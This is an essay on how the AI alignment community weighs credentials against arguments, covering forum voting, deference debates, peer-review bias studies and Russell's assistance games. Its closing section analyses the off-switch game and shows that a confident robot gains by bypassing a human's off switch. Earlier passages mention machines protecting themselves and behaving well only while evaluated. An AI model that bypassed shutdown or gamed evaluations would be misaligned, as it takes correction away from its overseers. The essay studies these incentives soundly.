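# Credentials and deference in the AI alignment community

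## The community, its forums and the scientists who joined late

AI alignment is the problem of keeping the goals and behaviour of highly capable AI systems compatible with human values, even under conditions that nobody has tested. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI. Success is hard to demonstrate because, as Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, an alignment researcher has to show that a system will not do something catastrophic. Nobody can test for that by letting the catastrophe happen, and a capable system might behave well only while it is being evaluated. Much of the field's early work therefore consisted of arguments about machines that did not yet exist, and the question of whose arguments to take seriously soon arose.

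Many of those arguments appeared on LessWrong, a public forum whose founding texts include advice to judge arguments by their reasons and not by the reputation of the person making them. Since about 2016, several of the most decorated scientists in computing and physics have made their own safety proposals. Some people in the field think the forum's regulars dismissed these scientists, while others think the scientists got the same scrutiny as anyone else would have.

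### Origins outside the universities

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer with no university degree, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, in 2000. The news site Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, traces modern alignment research to his work there. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) places both Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom at the start of the field.

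According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky made slower progress on safety research than he wanted, so he decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought the work required until there were enough people to carry it on with him. From 2006 he wrote on a group blog, Overcoming Bias, with the economist Robin Hanson and others. In 2009 he moved to a new site, LessWrong, and seeded it with daily essays, which readers call the Sequences. Activity slumped in 2015 and 2016, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, and a team under Oliver Habryka relaunched the site in 2017.

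People came into alignment through a blog about how to think and through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which many prominent researchers credit with helping them decide to join. Few of them held formal credentials in the subject, because hardly any existed. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) noted that the field still had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at the large machine learning meetings. Most of the money came from private donors, which removed one of the usual reasons for getting a doctorate.

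Outsiders judged the institute partly by its missing credentials. When the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) interviewed the institute, the interviewer saw little in its record that was impressive, meaning something many had tried and few had managed. The institute's side cited, among other things, a co-founder of Skype who had become a donor after spending several days around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and finding none. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky was still unpersuaded in May 2012. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* reproduces his objections, including a "lack of impressive endorsements". He thought that a group making such enormous claims should have won better-known supporters if it argued them well.

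That is inferring an argument's quality from the standing of its supporters. It is closely related to deference, which means moving one's belief towards another person's because of who they are, further than their stated reasons support. LessWrong's culture discourages both. But by Karnofsky's reasoning, the later arrival of famous scientists should have counted in the community's favour, and it did give the community prominent supporters, which it had lacked for a decade.

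Most academics kept their distance from AI alignment. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they wrote the subject off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. The alignment community was somewhat wary of academia in turn. The Alignment Forum's founders wrote in 2018, in a passage preserved on the EA Forum, that two decades earlier they might have built a conference or a journal, but that an online forum could provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. When a later forum post, *Publish or perish*, urged researchers to write for academic venues, one commenter replied that this might well take more time than it was worth for some of them, and that it was far from obvious that nearly everyone was doing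 too little of it.

Some of this distance came from convenience rather than principled distrust. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside academia gave him for staying out of the usual machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write papers for those venues, they were busy, and nobody wanted to write them. The distance has also shrunk. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

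### How the forums rank and admit work

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong, but staff review each newcomer's first post or comment before it goes live. They publish what they turn down, usually with some explanation. LessWrong's announcement of the *Rejected Content Section* presents this as a check on the staff's own judgement. Readers vote on posts and comments, and according to the LessWrong FAQ, an upvote should mean "I want to see more of this". Since 2022 readers have also been able to mark agreement or disagreement with a comment separately. The votes add up to a score, karma, which helps decide how long a post stays near the top of the front page. Moderators also pick about three posts a week to send to a mailing list of more than 30,000 people.

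Members accumulate karma across their posts and comments, and the more karma a member has, the more that member's votes count. On the scale that jimrandomh and others maintain on the site, an ordinary vote is worth one point, or two from a member with at least 1,000 karma. A "strong" vote, which takes a longer press of the button, is worth one point from a new account, six from a member with 1,000 karma, ten at 25,000 and sixteen at 500,000. One strong downvote from a member with 25,000 karma therefore cancels the upvotes of ten newcomers. Above certain karma thresholds, authors may also delete comments on their own posts and ban particular commenters.

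The same FAQ asks commenters to give their own perspective rather than "invoking authorities". On paper, this rule keeps outside authority out of the comments, but the voting system creates its own. A new user's votes count for one point each, even if that user has a Nobel Prize.

The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team opened in 2018, is smaller than LessWrong and much harder to join. Everything on it also appears on LessWrong, and its members can promote LessWrong posts to it. In 2021 it had between 50 and 100 members who could post without review. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* says that professional work on alignment does not guarantee membership, "even if you are doing really great work", and that an offer is likely only after several existing members are excited to see what someone writes. Others may submit a post and wait up to three days for a decision, and they get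 at least one sentence of explanation if it is rejected.

In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a contributor described how the moderators refused them membership after a "long and opaque process". The contributor, who was not a celebrity, had written summaries of 70 interpretability papers with a colleague. The post appeared on the Alignment Forum under both names, but without membership the contributor could not answer comments there. This is one side of one case, though it bears on any claim that the forum gives authors a fair chance to respond.

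In academic peer review, by contrast, an editor picks a few specialists, who read the whole paper and write reports, usually anonymously. The authors then revise, and the editor accepts or rejects the paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. On a forum, the first criticism can arrive within the hour, in public, and the author can answer it, but nobody has the job of reading the whole piece. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal that grew out of the field itself, wrote in April 2026 that forum feedback is "extremely uneven and illegible" and often lacks deep expert review for all but the most popular work. They criticized conferences about as harshly, describing the reviewers as rushed and weakly motivated. The founders have an interest in making these criticisms,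 since they are building an alternative, but both complaints are consistent with how each system recruits its readers.

Their remedy is to pay reviewers, probably between $500 and $2,000 a paper, and to print a reviewer's summary of strengths and caveats beside each accepted article. The journal began by inviting selected papers and planned to open to everyone in October 2026. Its senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, who developed assistance games with Stuart Russell, and Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate. The division between academia and the forums has shifted. But eminent scientists made their proposals in the decade before the journal existed, and most of the community's criticism of those proposals appeared on the forums.

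### The scientists

Eminence here means the standing a person has earned through recognised work. Credentials are the formal marks of that standing, such as prizes, chairs and citations. A senior entrant is a scientist who turns to AI safety late in their career, after establishing a reputation elsewhere. Nine eminent scientists are relevant to this section, and most of them are senior entrants.

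Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in 2016. He proposes machines that serve people's preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on neural networks. Bengio wants to build a "Scientist AI" that estimates what is true and has no goals of its own. Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize in Physics, has suggested giving AI something like a mother's instincts towards humanity. LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the danger is overstated and argues that the right architecture would keep machines controllable.

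Richard Sutton won the Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards. David Silver, who led the team behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, wrote with Sutton about agents that learn mainly from their own experience. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues for AI systems with mathematical proofs of safety. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, joined him in that proposal but had entered the field early, publishing an influential argument in 2008 that goal-seeking machines would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), the journal's managing editors, note in *An Alignment Journal* that Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, worked at OpenAI on ways to watermark AI output.

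### Five tests of a fair hearing

Whether these people got a fair hearing depends on what one means by fair, and it's easy to call a hearing fair when one likes the verdict. The sociologist Robert Merton's norms of science, which Navaie takes as a starting point, offer a firmer standard. Two of them are universalism, under which method counts rather than authority, and organised scepticism. Applied to a proposal and its critics, they suggest five tests.

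1. Did the critics address the actual text? A rebuttal of a headline or a stage remark fails if a paper with the details was there to read.
2. Did they give a specific objection, one that names the step that breaks and could itself turn out to be wrong? "He doesn't understand the problem" is too vague to answer.
3. Did the author get to reply, and did the critics weigh the reply? If the author never answered, the test stays open, and the silence is no mark against the critics.
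4. Did anyone try the idea, with a proof, an experiment or a prototype?
5. Did critics treat unknown authors alike? A famous name can bring extra hostility or extra patience, and either one fails.

Critics can pass all five and still reject the proposal. A warm welcome can fail, if readers admired the name and skipped the paper.

The fourth test needs a baseline, because a proposal that nobody tried was not singled out if proposals generally go untried. Navaie coded ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study (an organised attempt to make the system fail) of its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could still be as high as about 28%. The measure is also strict, since a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself. But the result suggests that neglect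 is common, so a case for bias would have to show that a proposal was neglected more than usual.

The fifth is the hardest to apply because it requires an unknown author with much the same idea, and such an author seldom exists. If one did, their post might have drawn only four comments or ended up in the rejected section.

### What the evidence consists of

The record is mostly forum posts and the comments under them, with some interviews and participants' recollections. Posts and comments are the best evidence because they are public and dated, and readers can check them against the text they criticise. Karma scores are weaker evidence because they mix interest with approval and give veterans more say, and because individual votes are private. A low score on a famous scientist's post could mean that readers found it wrong or badly written, or that they had seen the idea before.

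Interviews can also be poor evidence of how much people defer. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked people in the field, between March 2023 and February 2024, to answer from their own picture of the world as far as possible and avoid deferring to others. This is a good way to collect independent opinions, but it doesn't show how much those people usually defer. Recollections come from people with a stake in the outcome. Much of the judging also leaves no record, in a field where, according to Transformer, funders and researchers often share offices and friends.

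No known study systematically compares how the forums received proposals from eminent scientists and from everyone else. The closest is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which examines the community's forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to learn how the community sustains itself and spreads its ideas, not to measure how it treats newcomers' proposals. The remaining evidence is individual cases. Because these are the famous cases that people argued about, they can show whether a particular proposal got a fair hearing, but not how often proposals get one.

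## The argument for judging reasons and not reputations

Yudkowsky set out the reasoning behind LessWrong's norm in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), one of the Sequences. He argued that credentials lose most of their value as evidence once a competent reader has the whole argument.

### From truth to argument to expert belief

The essay opens with Arthur, who hears two surprising statements about rocks. One comes from Barry, a famous geologist, and Arthur gives it a 90% chance of being true. The other comes from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes, and Arthur gives it 10%. Yudkowsky does not object to Arthur judging the statements by who made them, since neither speaker offers reasons.

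Arthur then hears two surprising statements about physics, this time with explanations. David gives a detailed argument with references. Ernie's argument relies on several leaps of faith. Each says his explanation is the best he could give anyone. Arthur assigns a 90% probability to David's statement and 10% to Ernie's.

The two scenarios look alike until Arthur gets the information he was missing. If Barry and Charles each write up a full technical case, the cases are equally good, and the references check out, Barry has at best a minor advantage. If Arthur also learns that David and Ernie have the same credentials, whether both are physicists or both are clowns, David keeps nearly all of his advantage. People who know a speaker's credentials therefore still have reason to hear the argument, but once they fully know the argument, they have little left to learn from the credentials.

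Yudkowsky explains this asymmetry with an idea from probability theory. One fact screens off another when, once you know the first, the other tells you nothing more about the question. His example is a lawn sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and, while it runs, makes the sidewalk slippery 90% of the time. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery sidewalk is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler:

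P(slippery | night, sprinkler) = P(slippery | sprinkler)

He thinks expert opinion works in the same way, along a chain:

truth → quality of the argument → expert's belief

True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts tend to notice good arguments and change their minds. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that a good argument exists somewhere, and a good argument is a sign of truth. A reader who already knows how good the argument is can skip the expert:

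P(true | argument, expert) = P(true | argument)

Yudkowsky attaches two conditions to this argument. The reader has to know enough to follow the speaker's reasoning, since otherwise the technical details are "just impressive noises", and the speaker has to have given all of it, including any authorities it relies on. He also concedes that "in practice you can never completely eliminate reliance on authority". A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a single step may take intuitions that come only with thirty years of experience. He would believe a statement about probability slightly more if it came from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote influential books on the subject, than if he made the same statement himself. But he had also found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, and in that case the algebra was enough to show who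 was right.

That concession is larger than it looks, because the equation holds only for a reader who knows how good the argument is. A real reader has only an opinion about that, perhaps formed in an evening from a text that omits much of what persuaded its author. The reader can therefore still learn something from the expert's belief, and the less reliable the reader's own opinion is, the more there is to learn.

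### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 40% of safety proposals by famous authors are sound and 10% of those by unknown authors are. A reader checks each proposal and passes 90% of the sound ones. Write *p* for the share of sound proposals among authors of a given kind and *f* for the share of unsound proposals that the reader wrongly passes. Then:

P(sound | passed) = 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

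Suppose a careful reader passes 90% of sound proposals and only 1% of unsound ones. Out of 1,000 proposals by famous authors, this reader passes 360 of the 400 sound ones and 6 of the 600 unsound ones, so about 98% of the passed proposals are sound. Out of 1,000 by unknown authors, the reader passes 90 of the 100 sound ones and 9 of the 900 unsound ones, so about 91% of the passed proposals are sound. A reader this good can ignore the names with little loss of accuracy.

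If the reader instead wrongly passes 40% of unsound proposals, the proposals that pass are sound 60% of the time when their authors are famous and only 20% of the time when their authors are unknown. A reader who ignores the names will see no difference between two proposals with very different chances of being sound.

Strictly speaking, the famous name makes the same proportional difference for both readers. The odds that the famous author's proposal is sound are six times those of the other proposal, both before and after reading. After reading, they are 60 to 1 compared with 10 to 1 for the careful reader, and 3 to 2 compared with 1 to 4 for the careless one. But for the careful reader, both proposals are so likely to be sound that the difference hardly affects what to do.

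The norm therefore depends on how often the reader makes mistakes and how well an author's fame predicts sound proposals in the field. If only 12% of famous authors' proposals were sound, even the careless reader would end up giving such a proposal a 23% chance of being sound, compared with 20% for one by an unknown author, so nobody would need to look at the name.

Readers can also make the mistake of rejecting sound work. Both readers above reject only 10% of sound proposals, so a famous author's rejected proposal has at most a 10% chance of being sound. But suppose a reader rejects half of all sound proposals, while still passing only 1% of unsound ones. A famous author's proposal that this reader rejects has a 25% chance of being sound, compared with 5% for an unknown author's. A critic who is good at spotting flaws can still be bad at recognising a good idea in an unfamiliar form.

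### The quarrel over modesty

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in his short 2017 book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, which discusses when people should think they may be able to do something unusually well. He argues against "modest epistemology", a wariness of trusting one's own view of the world over other people's. Modesty has support from a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976, which shows that two ideal reasoners who start from the same beliefs cannot have common knowledge that they disagree. If you and a trusted peer have fully understood each other and still disagree, at least one of you has made a mistake, and a modest person sees no special reason to think it was the peer.

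In the book, Yudkowsky advises readers to spend most of their time on the question itself, and less than half on how reliable they and the authorities are. He does not tell them to ignore authorities, but he objects to throwing away information. He thinks someone who has studied probability and practised avoiding known errors should take that into account, and should not reason only as a member of the large class of people who think well of their own judgement.

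Yudkowsky argues that modesty has two absurd consequences. An advocate of modesty had suggested to him that people should treat every brain as a black box that emits opinions, with no reason to favour their own. Yudkowsky asked why the advocate did not then believe in God, as most people do. The advocate answered "just no", which meant that at some point he was trusting his own reasoning over the majority's. The second consequence is that a modest superintelligent machine would have to conclude that it was deluded, because many psychiatric patients have believed themselves far more intelligent than any human and all have been wrong.

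These examples work well against anyone who insists on the broadest possible comparison. They are weaker against someone who asks which people have tended to be right about questions of this kind, as Yudkowsky himself does. He once spent two months writing a script for teaching people about sunk costs, over the objections of his colleague Anna Salamon, who wanted to improvise a session and see what happened. The script failed, and afterwards he hesitated to disagree with her, especially when she had heard his reasons and was still unconvinced. He was deferring to her record with him, not to her public standing, which was lower than his at the time.

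A reader of the book's last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, commented that extreme modesty sounded obviously wrong but that they had never come across it. Gregory Lewis held something close to it, and posted a long defence on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus at about the time the book came out. He argued that on nearly every question your belief should follow the balance of opinion among your epistemic peers and superiors, meaning people at least as well placed to judge as you are, and that your own conviction should count for no more than one peer's. One commenter on the post worried that people would mistake this strong version of modesty for Yudkowsky's only target.

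Lewis's main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have heard all of each other's reasons, yet Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knows only that they are equally reliable would say 60%. Over thousands of such trees, the outsider would make smaller errors than someone who always sided with Adam. But Adam knows everything the outsider knows about the pair's reliability, so he should say 60% too. Larger groups do better still. Averaging ten people's independent estimates cuts the expected error to about a third, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. Lewis responds "How are you better?" to people who point out that experts are biased.

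Yudkowsky answers the symmetry argument by saying that ideal reasoners agree without having to aim for the middle, because each honestly tries to find the truth from all the evidence, including what the other believes. Lewis admits that averaging helps only to the extent that people's errors are independent, and that experts who trained together or read the same few authors may share their mistakes.

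Lewis also admits that it can be hard to tell who the experts are. If asked in the early 1940s whether anyone would soon build an explosive many orders of magnitude more powerful than those in use, specialists in explosives would probably have said no, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Picking the right group required knowing that the question was about physics, which already took considerable knowledge of the subject. AI alignment has this problem badly. A Turing Award for work on neural networks is surely relevant expertise on whether people could control a superintelligent machine, but how much it should count against ten years spent on that problem alone is itself a question about alignment.

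He reconciles modesty with open argument by proposing that people keep two estimates of how likely a claim is, one based on their own assessment and one that also accounts for everyone else's views. In discussion they should report the first, because others can learn from it and because passing on borrowed opinions leads people to count the same opinion twice. When they act, they should use the second. This seems right. It supports LessWrong's norm as a rule for commenting, since nobody would find the experts' mistakes if everybody deferred in discussion, but weakens it as a rule for what to believe.

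Lewis accused the rationalist and effective altruist communities of getting deference backwards. He wrote that they preached independence from outside experts, while their agreement with a few of their own "thought leaders" approached "fawning obeisance". He gave no data for this observation, but LessWrong's weighted voting would make such a pattern easy to sustain.

### Readers who cannot check the argument

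Yudkowsky's condition that the reader can follow the argument often isn't met. The philosopher John Hardwig built a theory on that fact in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), where he observed that he believed many things for which he had no evidence. As Almassi (2007) recounts in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Hardwig could imagine collecting the evidence for some of these beliefs, but the world is too large, and one person's time and intellect too limited, for him to collect it for all of them. He concluded that it can be rational to rely on an expert's good reasons without having those reasons yourself.

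Almassi accepts that people depend on experts in this way, and that experts depend on one another, but he rejects the idea that the person who relies on them has no evidence. If he is right, an expert's word can itself count as evidence, as it does in Yudkowsky's chain. On this reading, Hardwig and Yudkowsky hardly disagree about the principle. They differ over how often a reader can do without the expert, which Hardwig would say is rarely possible.

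Another philosopher, Thomas Grundmann, goes much further. His "preemption view", which *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) quotes and criticises, holds that once we learn what an authority believes, we should stop treating our own reasoning on that question as evidence. The critic worries that dividing people into experts and laypeople in this way is too close to the idea of a natural hierarchy of intelligence. The invented numbers above suggest a simpler objection, that preemption discards useful evidence even when the reader's judgement is poor. The careless reader passed 40% of unsound proposals, but a pass from that reader still doubled the chance that an unknown author's proposal was sound, from 10% to 20%.

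A reader's judgement can, however, be useless. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013) described reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct until Alexander read the rebuttals, which were so convincing that he felt foolish for having believed him. Then the replies to the rebuttals convinced him again. He broke this cycle by reading other cranks, whose theories about ancient history were just as persuasive but contradicted each other, so at least some of the arguments that convinced him had to be false. He decided to believe the professors of archaeology and to stop listening to clever arguments about the Bronze Age.

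Alexander says this is what probability theory recommends. If a false argument is as likely to convince you as a true one, being convinced is no evidence that the argument is true. In the worked example, such a reader passes 90% of both sound and unsound proposals. After reading, the famous author's proposal still has a 40% chance of being sound and the unknown author's 10%, so the reader can judge them only by reputation.

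Alexander did not recommend this helplessness for everything. He still usually trusted his own reasoning, except on carefully constructed arguments in fields he knew little about, and he thought only people who never learn the helplessness can discover that something basic is wrong. Some of his commenters thought he gave up too early. celandine13 said she could judge many odd claims well enough with some mathematics and a few scholarly papers, for instance by looking at the sample size or redoing the arithmetic. Chris Hallquist wrote that in the disputes he had followed, such as evolution against creationism, it eventually became clear who was right. Alexander replied that evolution was a special case, because biologists had answered creationists point by point, while historians rarely answer pseudohistory that way.

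That exchange is a good argument for public criticism, because readers should make fewer mistakes when they can see capable people on both sides answer each other. The exchange also explains why outsiders ask for endorsements, as Karnofsky did in 2012. Someone who had been misled by Velikovsky might sensibly have refused to accept the early arguments about alignment, however good they sounded.

### What a famous name does to reviewers

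*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how much trained readers rely on names when they have the whole paper in front of them. The study used one finance manuscript and its two real authors. Vernon L. Smith had a Nobel prize in economics and about 54,000 citations, while his co-author Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same university, so the institution's name could not explain any difference.

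A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper and received 534 reports. For the cleanest comparison, the team sent invitations with no author's name and then varied only what appeared on the manuscript:

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

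People were also more likely to agree to review the paper when the invitation named Smith. Of those who answered, 38.5% agreed, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua and 30.7% when it named no one. The people who agreed to review Inoua's paper knowing it was his were more lenient. With that effect included, Smith's advantage remained, and the paper still did worse under Inoua's name than with no name, but this second difference was no longer statistically significant.

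The reviewers all read the same paper, so it was no better under Smith's name than under Inoua's. Preferring it under Smith's name was not necessarily irrational, since a reviewer who finds a paper hard to judge could reasonably rely on the author's record, just as the careless reader in the example should. But the reviewers also answered specific questions about the manuscript, and they gave higher marks on all of them when it carried Smith's name, even on whether the figures and tables were appropriate, which they could judge by looking. Huber and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which a good impression of the author spreads to everything else. If they are right, a reader who tries to judge the argument first and then allows for the author's reputation will count the reputation twice.

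One manuscript cannot show how well this generalises, but Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) studied 500 in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, an experiment at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Two reviewers per paper could see the authors' names and two could not. An author counted as famous if they had at least three earlier papers at the conference and at least 100 publications overall. After adjusting for the scores of the reviewers who saw no names, having a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63, which would raise a 50% chance to about 62%. Authors from top universities and companies had similar or larger advantages.

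Some of that advantage could reflect real quality. The adjustment relied on the anonymous reviewers' scores, and the correlation between two such reviewers' scores for the same paper was only 0.38. If famous authors' papers were better in ways not reflected in these noisy scores, the estimated effect of fame would include that difference. The sighted reviewers could also see the names when choosing which papers to bid for, so some may have known the authors' earlier work.

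Other studies disagree about how much prestige counts. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment in which Peters and Ceci took twelve published papers by authors at prestigious institutions and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names. Editors or reviewers recognised three, and reviewers turned down eight of the other nine, often citing serious methodological flaws. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts and found that the author's country and university made little difference, as they report in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts*. But they varied the prestige of institutions, and a Nobel laureate's name may well be a stronger signal.

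The most consistent finding is that reviewers disagree a lot. *Blinded versus unblinded review* (UKSG, 2025) reports that when Tim Pleskac and colleagues compared anonymous and named reviewing at a conference on decision making, the largest effect was the variation between reviewers. An experiment at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, suggested that if the selection were repeated, only 38% to 64% of the accepted papers would be accepted again. *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (Information Matters, 2022) describes work in which hiding authors' names made reviewers disagree more. That could mean that names carry real information, or only that reviewers share the same prejudices.

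Specialists can disagree over which papers to accept without mistaking unsound work for sound, but their disagreement suggests that a careful reader with a 1% error rate is rare even among them. That weakens the practical case for ignoring reputation. The halo effect, however, strengthens the case for hiding reputation during a first reading, whereas LessWrong shows the author's name above every post.

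### Fields after a star scientist dies

Deference can also affect who contributes. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

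After a star's death, publications by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison fields. Publications by everyone else rose by about 9%, which made up for the loss within five years. The increase was largest among the most influential work, with the number of papers by non-collaborators that reached the top 1% by citations rising by roughly 38%. Most of the new contributors had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics but drew on ideas from elsewhere.

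Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a star was enough to deter outsiders, and in the working-paper version they concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". The stars do not seem to have excluded outsiders by controlling grant money, since only three of the 452 sat on a panel that judged grant applications in the five years before they died.

For AI alignment, this finding is at least as much a reason to listen to famous scientists from other fields as a reason not to. Senior entrants such as Bengio and Hinton are newcomers to a small field with its own established figures, including Yudkowsky, and the outsiders who revived the biomedical subfields were not necessarily novices either. If alignment works the same way, it could lose good ideas when its established figures discourage newcomers, even distinguished ones. But Azoulay and colleagues warn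 against applying their results to fields that organise research differently, and citations measure influence, which is only loosely related to being right.

These studies do not establish how well eminence in one field predicts sound proposals in another. Huber and colleagues used the same paper throughout, so they could not compare the quality of famous and unknown authors' work. Azoulay and colleagues did not test whether the stars' own claims were truer than other people's. Yudkowsky doubts that "legible geniuses" from other fields would do great work on alignment. Testing that guess would require a set of proposals by famous and unknown authors and a later verdict on which of them worked, and alignment has produced few such verdicts.

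## Stuart Russell's assistance games and the technical objection to them

Russell's assistance games are the oldest proposal that senior entrants have brought to alignment. He and his students stated them mathematically, so a reader can tell fairly exactly where the central argument works and where it fails.

Russell was already well known for his textbook, written with Peter Norvig, when he turned to safety. In 1998 he had also published an early paper on inverse reinforcement learning, which his proposal builds on. The 2010 edition of the textbook gives a small example of an alignment failure. If a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over.

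In 2021 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who was finishing his doctorate under Russell, described the work's origins on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast. Around 2014 and 2015 Russell was speaking about existential risk to AI researchers, most of whom knew little about it. The idea that people could simply turn a dangerous machine off kept coming up, and Russell's group wrote a paper on off switches largely in response. When Filan asked whether it had convinced anyone, Hadfield-Menell answered "Not really", because the people they were arguing with had moved on to other concerns. The paper's first audience was therefore academic AI researchers, not LessWrong, but one inspiration was a 2015 MIRI paper by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two others on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

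### A game with one hidden goal

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and estimates what reward the person was pursuing. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified two problems with using this to align a robot. First, the robot could adopt the person's goal as its own, so a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could end up trying to get coffee for itself. Second, the technique assumes that people act efficiently, as if nobody were learning from them, whereas someone teaching a robot would slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

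Their solution, known as CIRL after the paper's title, is a game between a human and a robot. It is the simplest kind of assistance game. At each step both players see the state of the world *s*, the human takes an action *a*ᴴ, the robot takes an action *a*ᴿ, and both receive the same reward:

R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ)

θ stands for the human's preferences. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each value θ might have. Because both receive the same reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it to the robot, so neither needs learning or teaching as a separate goal.

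In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51, so the human very slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. The robot could then infer only that θ is above 0.5, so its expected value for θ would be 0.75, and it would make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot interprets this as near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on their own two items and gains about 4 from the robot's.

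Finding the best strategies was practical only for tiny games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

### When a robot leaves its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the shutdown question to a single decision. A robot considering an action can take it immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or defer. Deferring in this game means announcing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch. The robot's payoff is whatever the outcome is worth to the human.

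Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a rational human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

A rational human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. That gain comes entirely from the 40% chance that acting would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, deferring to a rational human is strictly its best choice.

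Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10*e* = 6 − 10*e*

which beats acting only while *e* is below 0.4. More generally, let *p* be the robot's probability that the action is good. Acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. When acting looks better than switching off, the robot should therefore defer only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning that the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot thinks it is itself. Readers have much the same reason to listen to an expert.

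The incentive to defer disappears as the robot becomes confident. If *p* is 0.99, deferring is worthwhile only if the human is wrong less than 1% of the time. If *p* is 1, the robot gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human and loses by deferring to anyone else. The calculation is the same whether or not the robot is right, so a robot that is certain a disastrous action is worth +10 will also bypass a fallible human.

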